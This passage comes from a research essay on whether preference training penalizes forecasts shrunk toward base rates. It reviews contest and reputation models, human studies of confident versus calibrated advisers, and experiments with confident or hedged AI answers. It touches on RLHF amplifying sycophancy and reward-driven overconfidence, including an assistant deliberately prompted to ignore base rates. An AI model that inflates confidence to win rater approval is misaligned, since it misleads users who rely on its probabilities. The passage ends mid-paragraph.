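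Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the general condition for this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They were studying models' tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, but their theorem covers any measurable feature of an answer, including extremity. Training makes bold answers more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher among the original model's bold answers than among its other answers, where r is an answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. This amounts to comparing average scores when the penalty is strong, but a few very high scores can decide the result when it is weak. Suppose every shrunk answer scores 0, while one in ten bold answers scores 1 and the rest score −0.5. Bold answers have the lower average, and training at β = 1 makes them rarer. At β = 0.1, training multiplies their odds by about 2,200.

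Training also changes the model less when the original model almost never or almost always gives a bold answer to a question, because its answers then vary little. Shapira and colleagues found a similar effect when developers don't train the model further but sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If 10% of a model's answers are bold and the reward model always prefers those, picking the best of 16 answers yields a bold one 81% of the time.

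These figures all describe the ideal end point of training. Shapira and colleagues note that practical algorithms approximate it only when they run nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. In the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, about 55% of Phi-4's forecasts still had Brier scores between 0.05 and 0.5 after training, so most forecasts had not gone to 0% or 100%. The researchers stopped training after a few passes through the data, when accuracy leveled off.

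### Contests with a single prize

Forecasting contests give human forecasters a similar incentive. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modeled forecasters who care about both their own score and beating a rival, and found that they should typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%. Well-calibrated people can then look overconfident to anyone who assumes their reports match their beliefs, although a reader who understands the incentive can correct for it.

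Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and expects a rival to report 90%. By the forecaster's own estimate, honestly reporting 80% has a 20% chance of winning, because it wins only if the event doesn't happen. Any report above 90% wins if the event happens, so it has an 80% chance. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly better than every other report, because such a rule has finitely many possible results while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities. They avoid this problem with a lottery that uses scores to set each entrant's chance of winning.

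Some contestants act on these incentives. According to Witkowski and colleagues, the winner of a 2017 competition to predict college basketball games modeled the other entrants' submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, analyzed contests to predict a number. Suppose that very many teachers each give the same student a separate test, and that a prize goes to the teacher whose forecast is closest to the student's long-run average. As before, the mean for all students is 50, luck and ability have equal spreads, and one teacher sees a score of 80. The honest forecast is 65. A forecast slightly above 65 is almost as likely to be exactly right, and if it is right, the teacher shares the prize with fewer rivals, because honest forecasts cluster near 50. In the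 model, the best reply to honest rivals is 80, the raw score with no shrinkage. If every teacher reasons this way, the forecasts spread out and exaggerating helps less, so in equilibrium a teacher who saw an 80 forecasts 68.5.

This exaggeration can help someone who averages the forecasts. If the student's true average is 70, the honest forecasts average 60 and the contest forecasts average about 62.4. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl and colleagues, 2013) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the forecasters share some information. An average of honest forecasts is too close to the base rate, and competition partly corrects this for the same reason that extremizing does.

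Evidence from professional forecasters mostly fits the contest theory. If forecasters exaggerate, their high forecasts should tend to be too high and their low ones too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that most studies find this pattern, including recent work on stock analysts' earnings forecasts. They also note that the pattern's statistical significance is disputed, because forecasters who miss the same surprise make correlated errors.

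Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by hedging. Many researchers had assumed that honesty would win in contests with enough events, as it does in the comparison of 70% and 95%. Suppose one forecaster knows that each of ten events has a 90% chance, while a rival knows nothing and always says 50%. By the midpoint rule, reporting 90% wins if more than 70% of the events happen, while reporting 70% wins if more than 60% do. Counting a tie as half a win, hedging to 70% raises the chance of winning from about 96% to 99%, even though it worsens the expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13.

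In the proof, the base rate is 50%, so a leader who hedges also shrinks too far toward the base rate. With 32 or more events and true chances of 90%, reporting 70% beats every strategy whose typical deviation from the truth is less than 4 points, if the rivals are also nearly honest. Monroe and colleagues found, however, that two closely matched forecasters report almost honestly when each is uncertain about the other's forecasts and neither is a heavy favorite. With more than two forecasters, each has to beat the best of the others, which Monroe and colleagues expect to bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

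### Reputation and shading toward the prior

A forecaster who wants a reputation for ability may have the opposite incentive. In a second model by Ottaviani and Sørensen, an evaluator sees a forecast, later sees the outcome, and then judges how good the forecaster's information was. The forecaster does not know in advance how good that information is.

Suppose again that a teacher sees a score of 80. An evaluator who expects honest shrinkage will infer that score from a forecast of 65. But the teacher expects the student's true average to be about 65, so a score of 80 would make the test look poor. The teacher would look better if the evaluator inferred a score of 65. An honest teacher who saw a 65 would forecast 57.5, so the teacher's best report is 57.5, which in effect shrinks the score twice. This incentive disappears if the evaluator measures only the distance between forecast and outcome,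 or mistakes the forecast for the raw test score.

If the evaluator understands the incentive, the teacher cannot fool them this way, but also cannot convey the exact score. In one equilibrium, the teacher reveals only whether the score was above or below 50, and the evaluator treats "above" as a forecast of 55.6 and "below" as a forecast of 44.4. These forecasts are less informative than honest ones but are not systematically too close to the mean.

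| What the teacher wants | Forecast after a score of 80 |
|---|---|
| Lowest expected squared error | 65 |
| To win a large contest against honest rivals | 80 |
| To win a large contest in which everyone exaggerates | 68.5 |
| To impress an evaluator who expects honesty | 57.5 |
| To impress an evaluator who expects strategic reports | 55.6 |

The direction can reverse when experts know how good their information is. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, point out that better-informed experts shrink less and so give more extreme forecasts on average. A teacher with a more reliable test might forecast 74 after a score of 80. If the evaluator expects honest forecasts, a teacher with a less reliable test can look better by forecasting more than 65. Ottaviani and Sørensen also describe a model by Prendergast and Stole in which managers exaggerate for this reason and the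 evaluator never sees the outcome.

Professional forecasters often must consider both their reputations and contests, and *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) covers both in a single framework. In the laboratory, *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani) found that participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the reputation theory predicts, but also behaved in ways it does not predict.

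### How closely training resembles a contest

Ordinary preference training is closest to the case in which the rater does not know the outcome. In that case, forecasts become less shrunk if raters neglect base rates, more extreme if raters like extremity, and more cautious if raters like caution (a negative t in the formula). So we can't tell from the mathematics alone whether preference training penalizes shrinkage. It depends on what raters and reward models prefer.

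The effect of training on known outcomes is easier to predict. If each label records only which of two forecasts was closer to a single outcome, the labels favor extreme probabilities. Weighting the labels by the difference in Brier score would also capture how much better the closer forecast scored. The incentive to protect a lead probably matters little here, because the two answers usually come from the same model and each comparison covers one event.

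The reputational incentive to be cautious is also likely to be weak, because it requires an evaluator who connects a forecast with its author and later checks the outcome. A rater comparing two unnamed answers usually does neither. The incentive to exaggerate to look well informed doesn't depend on checking the outcome, since a rater who takes a bold number as a sign of knowledge would reward it immediately.

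The analogy to a contest is weakest in how forecasts change. A contestant works out which report is most likely to win, whereas training just makes the kinds of answers that scored well more common, so a model need not have any goal of winning. Its forecasts can become bolder only if they already vary in boldness and the reward model responds to that variation. The reward model also scores whole answers, so if raters choose answers for their confident tone, the trained model may learn the tone without changing its probabilities. If few comparisons involve forecasts, any effect on probabilities depends on how the model generalizes from other kinds of answers, which none of these theories describe.

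## Experiments on how people judge human advisers

Whether preference training penalizes shrinkage depends largely on which forecasts raters prefer. Psychologists have studied which human forecasters people prefer since the 1990s, mostly by asking people to rate or choose between advisers who differ in confidence. Some studies vary how far a probability lies from 50%, and others vary only whether the adviser admits any uncertainty. None seems to compare a forecast shrunk toward a stated base rate with an unshrunk version of it.

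### A calibrated adviser against an overconfident one

Yates, Price and colleagues (1996), in *Good probabilistic forecasters*, compared ordinary people's judgments of probability forecasts with formal scores. People put a lot of weight on whether a forecast was "categorically correct", which for a yes-or-no event means on the right side of 50%. They also paid special attention to how extreme it was, wanted a good explanation, and changed their judgments when the same information was laid out differently. The Brier score doesn't jump at 50%. If an event happens, a forecast of 51% scores only 0.02 better than a forecast of 49%, even though only the 51% forecast is categorically correct.

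Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested whether people prefer forecasters who make extreme judgments. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, both advisers always leaned the same way on a stock, but the overconfident one's forecasts were 15 points more extreme, so that a 65% chance of a rise became 80%. Both were right about the direction of 18 of the 24 stocks, and the students got feedback on how the advisers had done.

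This is the closest research on human advisers has come to comparing the 60% and 80% answers about the bill. But the only base rate the students could consider was the roughly 50% chance that any stock rises. The calibrated adviser's forecasts were therefore closer to both the base rate and 50%, so we can't tell whether the students would also have preferred a forecast of 3% over one of 7% for a rare bankruptcy.

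A simplified version of the task shows how the overconfident adviser could look better while scoring worse. Suppose the calibrated adviser gives every predicted direction a 75% chance and the overconfident adviser gives it 90%. The overconfident adviser's Brier score is better by about 0.05 on the 18 stocks where both are right and worse by about 0.25 on the other 6, so its average is worse, at 0.21 compared with 0.19. But anyone who judges stock by stock which adviser came closer will pick the overconfident one three times in four. Sah and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from Keren and Teigen (2001), say such an adviser can seem "more accurate, more often".

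We can also apply the model of a rater who doesn't know the outcome to this version, where b is the rater's own belief and t is the taste for extremity. A rater who believed 75% would prefer the 90% forecast only if t were more than 0.15, but one who believed anything above 82.5% would prefer it even if t were zero. Price and Stone's results are consistent with either kind of rater.

Price and Stone attributed the preference to a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In two of the experiments, an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought that adviser was. In one, it also affected how many correct calls they thought the adviser had made, even though the advisers had leaned the same way as each other every time. Both impressions were related to which adviser the students preferred. Students who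 scored higher on "need for cognition", a liking for effortful thought, appeared to favor the overconfident adviser more, so laziness doesn't seem to explain the preference.

According to Sah and colleagues, Keren and Teigen suggested in *Why is p = .90 better than p = .70?* that people prefer extreme probabilities because they draw a sharper contrast between what will happen and what won't. Price and Stone acknowledged that this might explain their own results. The preference makes sense when forecasters are calibrated, because a calibrated forecaster who says 90% knows more than one who says 70%. It misleads people only when the extra confidence isn't backed by extra information, which nobody can tell from a single forecast.

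Extreme forecasts may appeal to people partly because the numbers are high. In eight studies, marketing researchers found that people put more trust in forecasters who gave an event a higher chance of happening, because they inferred that those forecasters were more confident and had done a deeper analysis. When an event is likely, a higher forecast is also a more extreme one, so a preference for high numbers looks the same as a preference for extreme ones. But if the effect holds at low probabilities, people would trust a 20% chance of bankruptcy over a 7% chance, although 7% is the more extreme forecast.

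### What people do when they can check the adviser

Price and Stone's students still preferred overconfidence after getting feedback, but in other experiments feedback turned people against it. Sah and colleagues describe experiments in which Tenney and colleagues (2007 and 2008) gave participants made-up eyewitness testimony. A mistake badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less damage to a hesitant witness's. Tenney and colleagues argued that people presume an informant is well calibrated until they get evidence, then check whether the informant's confidence matched the facts.

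Sah and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other in an experiment with prizes for accuracy. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After making an estimate, each participant saw an adviser's answer and could revise. The adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-length picture, gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which averaged 95% for half the advisers and 30% for the other half. On the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

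Participants rated advisers who were always wrong as less credible when they were confident (an average of 2.23 on a five-point scale) than when they were unconfident (2.84). Confidence slightly raised the ratings of advisers who were always right (4.00 compared with 3.67). When participants revised their estimates, they moved 84% of the way toward accurate advisers and 54% of the way toward inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how far they moved.

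In a second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, some participants got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some got none, and others could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. The best possible answer earned two tickets. The table shows how far people moved from their own estimates toward the adviser's.

| Feedback on the adviser | 95% confident adviser | 30% confident adviser |
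|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

The gap with free feedback was not statistically significant, but the other two gaps were. Participants without feedback also rated the confident advisers as more credible, by 3.54 to 3.20. The 3.54 was well below the 4.41 that participants gave a confident adviser after seeing five correct answers, so they rated confident advisers as less credible without proof of accuracy, even though they followed their advice almost completely.

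Confidence also discouraged checking. When people could buy feedback, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser did, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. People who never bought any moved 83% of the way toward the advice of confident advisers and 42% of the way toward that of unconfident ones, while buyers moved about two-thirds of the way toward both. Participants chose whether to buy, so buyers may have been more skeptical to begin with.

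A rater who compares two forecasts of a June vote in January is in the same position as the group without feedback. But we shouldn't conclude too much from that group's behavior. Anyone who takes stated confidence at face value ought to move farther toward an adviser who is 95% sure than toward one who is 30% sure. Sah and colleagues also varied only the adviser's confidence in an estimate, not the estimate itself. Shrinkage in this task would have meant naming a weight closer to the average person's. Numerical forecasts, at least, can be close to the average and still be stated with great confidence. Sah and colleagues point out that someone can be certain that next year will be no warmer or colder than this year.

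Sah and colleagues gave several reasons why feedback might not have helped Price and Stone's calibrated adviser. The students seem to have had no money at stake, so they may have been less attentive. The overconfident adviser's forecasts were closer to the outcomes for most stocks. The advisers also differed by only 15 points, which may have been too little for anyone to notice the overconfidence. The gap in the weight experiments averaged 65 points.

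The size of the gap matters for shrinkage because a shrunk forecast and an unshrunk one often differ by 10 or 20 points. Even so, someone who kept careful records could have caught the overconfident adviser in the simplified stock example, because an adviser whose 90% forecasts were calibrated would get 18 or fewer out of 24 right only about 3% of the time. Someone who sees only one forecast and no outcome can't make this check.

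### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

The strongest evidence against a general preference for boldness comes from *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Gaertig and Simmons suspected that earlier researchers had confused a dislike of unsure advisers with a dislike of uncertain advice. In most of the studies, people received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast and rated the advice. In two, they chose between two advisers.

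Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick one who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. This choice resembles the pairwise comparisons used in preference training.

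Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice ...*, then measured whether people act on a forecast that comes with a confidence interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the answer. In most of the 12 studies, participants predicted a number, such as the total points in an upcoming football game, and then saw an adviser's best guess, usually from a statistical model. Some saw only the guess, such as 45 points, and others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own number or the adviser's, and accurate submissions earned a bonus.

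In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The result did not depend on how wide the interval was, how good the advice was, or whether people knew the adviser's record. The studies were all preregistered and had 17,615 participants in total, so the result is much less likely to be a fluke than one from a few hundred students.

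The reason the intervals helped is less clear. Gaertig and Simmons suggested that an adviser who pretends to know the exact score is hard to believe, and that people use the interval to check their own guesses. Someone who had guessed 70 points would see that 70 was outside the model's range, and might defer to the model even if they had no preference for uncertainty. But people have responded well to intervals in other settings too. Gaertig and Simmons cite Joslyn and LeClerc (2016), who found that people trusted projections of temperature and sea level more when they came with a 90% interval.

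In contrast, Gaertig and Simmons cite Radzevick and Moore (2011), who studied advisers competing for clients, as finding that people are more likely to choose advisers who give more precise estimates. Rude (2023) compared the two groups of findings and asked whether people's view of the uncertainty could explain the difference. People might expect an expert to know a fact that can be looked up, but accept a range for something that depends on chance, such as a football score. This can't be the whole explanation, because stock prices also depend heavily on chance and Price and Stone's students still preferred the bolder adviser.

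Much of the conflict arises because the experimenters changed different things. Price and Stone changed the forecast itself, from 65% to 80%, while the interval studies kept the best guess the same and changed only the stated uncertainty. A person can easily like both the bolder number and the honest-looking interval. An answer that gave the bill "about an 80% chance, though anything from 70% to 90% is plausible" would satisfy both preferences and still be 20 points too high.

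A preference for narrow intervals could even favor shrinkage. For the student who scored 80, the shrunk forecast of 65 has a typical error of about 7 points, compared with 10 for a forecaster who repeats the 80. If both forecasters reported their errors honestly, the one who shrank the score would give the narrower interval, because combining the score with the mean uses more information than the score alone.

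The 2018 studies are harder to reconcile with the stock experiments, because a flat statement that a team will win seems bolder than a probability, and people did not prefer it. However, people may not take a flat prediction to mean 100%. When psychologists in San Diego asked 75 people how they understood the prediction that an earthquake would be larger or smaller than a certain size, 79% chose a reading such as "a very good chance". If most people understand flat predictions this way, then a choice between "they will win" and "there's a 70% chance they will win" mainly tests the wording, and we would learn little from it about whether people prefer a forecast of 70% or 90%.

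The clearest penalty in these studies was for verbal hedging. If raters share this preference, a forecaster should do better writing "60%" than "I'm not sure, maybe 60%". Emphatic confidence can also backfire. Teigen (2025), in *The two faces of probability*, describes finding that people trusted the plain statement that Jack has two cars more than the statement that it is certain that he has two cars. Teigen's explanation is that mentioning certainty suggests that someone has doubts.

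### Judging a forecast after the outcome

People who know the outcome often judge a forecast by its wording, or by which outcome it favored, more than by its error. Long before Gaertig's work, Teigen asked people about two forecasters of the oil price. One said it was "possible" that the price would reach $20 by October, and the other said this was "not quite certain". About two-thirds of one group thought the "not quite certain" forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20 and asked who had been more right. Two-thirds chose the forecaster who had said "possible". That forecaster's probability seemed lower, and therefore farther from the truth, but the wording emphasized that the price might reach $20.

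Yeung (2014), in *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, asked people to judge a forecast of a game that University B went on to win. Some read that University B had a 30% chance of winning, and others read that University A had a 70% chance. Both versions give the same probabilities, so both have a Brier score of 0.49. But across seven experiments with various predictions, people judged a forecast to be more accurate when it named the outcome that occurred. This held even for people who saw both versions and agreed that they were equivalent.

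Naborn (2024) found a related preference for forecasters who pick the winner. One pundit predicts that Smith will win an election by 9 points, another predicts that Jones will win by 1, and Smith wins by 3. The second pundit was off by 4 points and the first by 6, but the 164 participants preferred the first, who had picked the winner. That standard may be sensible for someone who only cares who won, but as a measure of a forecaster's skill it ignores most of the information in the forecast.

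Judging forecasts by whether they favored the outcome that occurred doesn't necessarily penalize shrinkage. Forecasts of 80% and 60% get the same credit, since both predict that the bill will pass. Shrinkage sometimes changes the predicted outcome, as when it lowers a naive 60% to a well-calibrated 45%. In that case, the shrunk forecast will predict the outcome correctly 55% of the time. Over many such events, people who count correct predictions would come to favor the forecaster who shrinks.

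A calibrated forecaster will still look wrong fairly often. In Collins and Mandel (2019), *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, 258 people imagined acting on a financial adviser's forecast about whether a stock would rise substantially. The adviser called the rise "likely" or "unlikely", or gave it about a 70% or 20% chance. Participants then learned what the stock had done. Advisers' credibility scores averaged about 7 when the more probable outcome had occurred and about 4 when it hadn't. The choice between words and numbers mattered only for the low probabilities. Advisers who had said "unlikely" scored lower than those who had said "about a 20% chance" if the stock rose, and higher if it fell.

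An adviser whose 70% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will get the lower kind of rating three times in ten. In principle, people should penalize a less shrunk forecast more for each miss, as they did confident advisers in the weight experiments. But a less shrunk forecast misses just as often if it stays on the same side of 50%, so people who attend mainly to a forecast's direction will not see the difference.

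People can favor one forecast before the outcome is known and another afterward. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 250 people about two geologists who had predicted how far lava would flow from a volcano. One geologist gave a range of 25 to 35 km and the other gave 5 to 55 km. Before the eruption, 88% of the participants thought the narrow range conveyed more certainty, and 87% thought the geologist who gave it was using the more advanced prediction models. Participants then learned that the lava had flowed 45, 55 or 65 km and rated how correct each forecast was on a seven-point scale. Depending on the distance, the average rating was 2.3 to 3.2 for the narrow range and 4.1 to 5.5 for the wide range. Telling half of the participants that both geologists thought 30 km most likely made no difference.

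People made the same distinction when the two forecasts did not disagree. In another experiment, one geologist gave a 50% chance that floodwater would extend 4 to 7 km, and a second gave a 90% chance that it would extend 2 to 9 km. Both statements can be true of a single forecast. The flood always ended outside the narrower range, which should happen half the time with a 50% range. Participants still rated the first geologist's prediction between 2.6 and 3.9 for correctness, and the second's about 6.

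A narrow range is not the same as an unshrunk estimate, and Teigen and colleagues did not ask which geologist people would rather have hired. But the reversal shows that ratings can depend heavily on whether people give them before or after learning the outcome. Raters in preference training usually give theirs before, when a narrow range looks like expertise. If they knew the outcome, the narrow range would lose that advantage, but they still wouldn't be good judges of probability, since they would reward a range for being wide enough to contain whatever happened.

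Evaluators also learn too much from single outcomes. Meloso and colleagues used colored balls in a laboratory test of forecasters' reputations. A reporter saw the color of a ball's shell and reported it, truthfully or not, to an evaluator. Each ball also had a hidden core, which was more often blue than orange. The evaluator saw the message and the core, then estimated the chance that the shell had been informative about the core. When blue cores were very common, reporters in the theory's equilibrium would say "blue" whatever they saw. The message would then reveal nothing about the shell, so the evaluator should have stayed at 50% whatever the color of the core. Evaluators instead gave an average of 56% when a "blue" message matched the core and 30% when it did not.

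Saying "blue" regardless of the shell amounts to reporting the base rate and suppressing the evidence, so evaluators marked down forecasters who had reported the base rate and turned out to be wrong. This made the base-rate message less attractive, although it remained the forecaster's best choice. About a third of the messages were truthful even when a lie would have paid better. Meloso and colleagues show that evaluators would behave this way if they mistook accuracy for honesty. Such evaluators would discourage forecasters from shrinking too far, but they would also sometimes punish a forecaster who had shrunk by the right amount and been unlucky.

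### When it is reasonable to credit boldness

The psychologists in San Diego argued that preferring the bolder forecaster can be good reasoning, rather than a mistake or at best a useful shortcut. They asked students to imagine two classmates who each claim to be good at predicting events. One says that the next person to enter the room will be under 6 feet 8 inches tall, and the other says over 6 feet 8. The person turns out to be 6 feet 7. Among students who did not have to explain their choice, 56% judged the classmate who had wrongly said "over" to be the better predictor. Among those who had to give a reason, almost 40% chose that classmate, and nearly all of them mentioned how rare such tall people are. When the dividing line was 5 feet 8 and the person was 5 feet 7, few students chose the forecaster who had been wrong.

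In a second experiment, the students compared two theories of earthquakes in a place where only one quake in a thousand exceeds magnitude 6.0. One theory predicted a quake above 6.0, the other predicted one below, and the quake measured 5.9. Of the students who did not have to explain themselves, 54% thought the theory that wrongly predicted a quake above 6.0 was more likely to be true.

We can defend this choice by treating each prediction as a spread of possible magnitudes. The bold prediction, "above 6.0," could stand for a bell curve with 69% of its area above 6.0. "Below 6.0" is a much safer claim, so its curve might have the same width but 98% of its area below 6.0, which puts its center near magnitude 4. At 5.9, the magnitude of the actual quake, the bold theory's curve is more than five times as high as the safe theory's. The quake was therefore much closer to what the bold theory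 led people to expect, even though it fell on the wrong side of the line. This argument depends on people hearing the safe prediction as the more confident one. In a third experiment, which used the height predictions, 52% of participants thought the safe forecaster was more confident, and only 17% thought the bold forecaster was.

Yaniv and Foster (1995) found something similar for ranges. In their example, two judges estimate US federal spending on education in 1987. One says $20 billion to $40 billion, the other says $18 billion to $20 billion, and the answer is $22.5 billion. Most people thought the second judge was better, although only the first judge's range contained the answer. If people assume that such ranges contain the truth less than half the time, as most people's ranges do, then the second judge may well have thought $22.5 billion more likely than the first judge did. The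 participants who heard about the volcano gave the opposite verdict, but they had to say how correct each prediction was, not which judge was better.

In the earthquake experiment, a "bold" forecast was one far from the base rate, so the experiment is more relevant to shrinkage than a comparison of 65% with 80%. A forecaster who departs from the base rate and comes close to the actual outcome probably has information that others lack. As Ottaviani and Sørensen pointed out, better-informed experts shrink their forecasts less. So when forecasters differ in what they know, preferring the bolder one can be a way to choose the better informed.

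That defense works only if the person judging the forecasts knows the outcome. The students knew that a very tall person had walked in. If they hadn't known, they should have judged a prediction that the next person would be over 6 feet 8 almost certain to fail. The defense also requires that the bolder forecaster might know more. Two answers from a language model to the same question usually draw on the same information, so a rater has no such reason to expect the bolder one to be better informed.

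## Experiments on how people respond to confident and hedged AI answers

A person who reads an AI answer may like it, rely on it, or make a better decision because of it. Studies of AI advice often don't separate these outcomes, but only liking resembles a preference label, because a rater compares two answers without acting on either. People's choices can change when they have to rely on an adviser. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which studied values rather than confidence, participants who compared answers tended to choose an AI adviser that shared their reasons over one that shared their decisions. This preference weakened when they picked an adviser for new tasks.

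### A forecasting assistant that ignores base rates

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which some people used a forecasting assistant designed to neglect base rates. In November 2023, 991 participants predicted six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the level of a stock index and the number of commercial flights in operation on a certain day. Each participant could consult one of three AI assistants. The first was GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a "superforecaster" (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) by starting from base rates and adjusting for current information. The second was the same model, instructed to pose as a superforecaster but ignore base rates, take an extreme position and admit no uncertainty. The third, given to the control group, was a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

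People who used the superforecasting assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and people who used the overconfident one had an average error 28% lower. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant, and it depended on a question about the computing power of the bitcoin network. Many people guessed far too low on that question, perhaps because they confused the figure with the price of a bitcoin. The median guess in the overconfident group was about 100,000 times as high and happened to be closer. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, and the difference was significant. But the researchers had not planned to drop the question, so this result needs replication.

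Without the bitcoin question, the group's median forecast was also less accurate with the overconfident assistant, which individual errors do not show. The median's error averaged 0.28 with that assistant, compared with 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant (in standard deviations of the control group's errors). When the researchers asked the overconfident assistant for its own forecasts, all six were too high, by between 13% and 471%. If it pushed many people in the same direction, their errors would not have canceled out.

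Schoenegger and colleagues invited general feedback but reported no ratings of the assistants, so we don't know whether people liked the overconfident one more. That assistant was instructed to depart from historical trends whatever the evidence and to give only the arguments on its own side, so it was not simply an unshrunk version of the other.

### Which forecasts people trust

No published experiment appears to have asked people to choose between a calibrated and an overconfident AI forecast. The closest is in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), where different people saw different versions of the same forecasts. In one task, 150 people read 20 forecasts of rain and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw forecasts of whether borrowers would repay. After learning each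 outcome, they rated their trust in the system.

Some participants saw a neural network's raw probabilities, which had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.089 for rain. Others saw calibrated probabilities, with an ECE of 0.008. In a third version, most of the calibrated probabilities were made more extreme to offset people's tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. This adjustment changes 80% to about 94% and 20% to about 13%.

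Trust did not differ significantly among these versions. People's actions followed the extremized version most closely, but this doesn't mean they made better decisions. With only 30 to 35 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest preference. The rain task also could not distinguish shrinkage toward the base rate from hedging toward 50%, because participants read that it rained about half the time. Still, the results don't show a strong preference for extreme probabilities from an AI system, at least when people see the outcomes.

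A much larger experiment found a small preference for confidence. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer about caring for a plant, a physics problem or the dose of a drug. Most answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a sentence or a percentage (85% or 30%). People rated high-confidence answers as slightly more accurate (3.77 compared with 3.62 on a five-point scale). They also rated correct answers higher than incorrect ones, by almost the same amount (3.77 compared with 3.62).

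When participants then learned whether the answer was correct, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points for high-confidence answers and 0.41 for low-confidence ones. The fall may have been larger for high-confidence answers partly because high confidence had raised the first ratings. In the second ratings, whether the answer was correct mattered far more than anything else. Preference raters usually rate answers without being told whether they are correct. Unlike the participants, they compare answers side by side, and Warren and colleagues suggest that this might have produced stronger preferences in their experiment.

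People may also misunderstand a stated probability. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its work. A rater who misreads the number in one of these ways might prefer an 80% forecast to a 60% one because it seems better researched.

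### Relying on confident wording

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI agent's answers to hard questions about capital cities or look the answers up. Participants saw only the opening words of each answer. They relied on confident openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones such as "The answer is" about as often, so a model that leaves out its doubts can seem as sure as one that says it is certain. When the opening expressed doubt, participants chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

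Three new groups of 25 then played 50 rounds in which they saw full answers and got feedback after each choice. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored nothing. In one group, the agent was confident whenever it was right and doubtful whenever it was wrong, and players averaged 97%. In the second group, five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong. Players averaged 76% during this phase and only 86% afterward, although the agent's confidence now matched whether it was right. In the third group, five of the first 20 answers were doubtful but right. Players averaged 66% during this phase but recovered to 98% afterward.

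Zhou and colleagues concluded that people recover more easily from a model's underconfidence than from its overconfidence. They also said the second group relied too much on confident answers in the early rounds, because players relied on 81% of them when only 66% were right. But under these rules, relying on an answer with a two-thirds chance of being right gains a third of a point on average, so a player who couldn't tell the right answers from the wrong ones should have relied on all the confident answers. The lasting damage is better evidence of harm than the early reliance, although the groups were small and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants.

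*Beyond Predictions* (2025) also found that participants were more likely to follow wrong AI advice when the AI was overconfident than when its confidence was calibrated.

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested bilingual speakers on a similar task in English and in French, German or Japanese. On average, participants relied on about 65% of strongly worded answers, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but people who spoke both languages were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. Multiplying reliance by the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong gives a 12% risk of relying on a wrong answer in Japanese, compared with 7% in English. If raters' preferences vary by language in the same way,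 a dislike of hedging in English-language comparisons may not carry over to other languages.

### Hedges and better decisions

A hedge helps people decide only if it appears on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game in which a person who could not see the board described a piece, and GPT-4.1 had to find and place it. The 210 participants read these exchanges and judged how likely it was that the AI had placed the intended piece, then said whether they would accept the move. Only 36% of the moves were correct.

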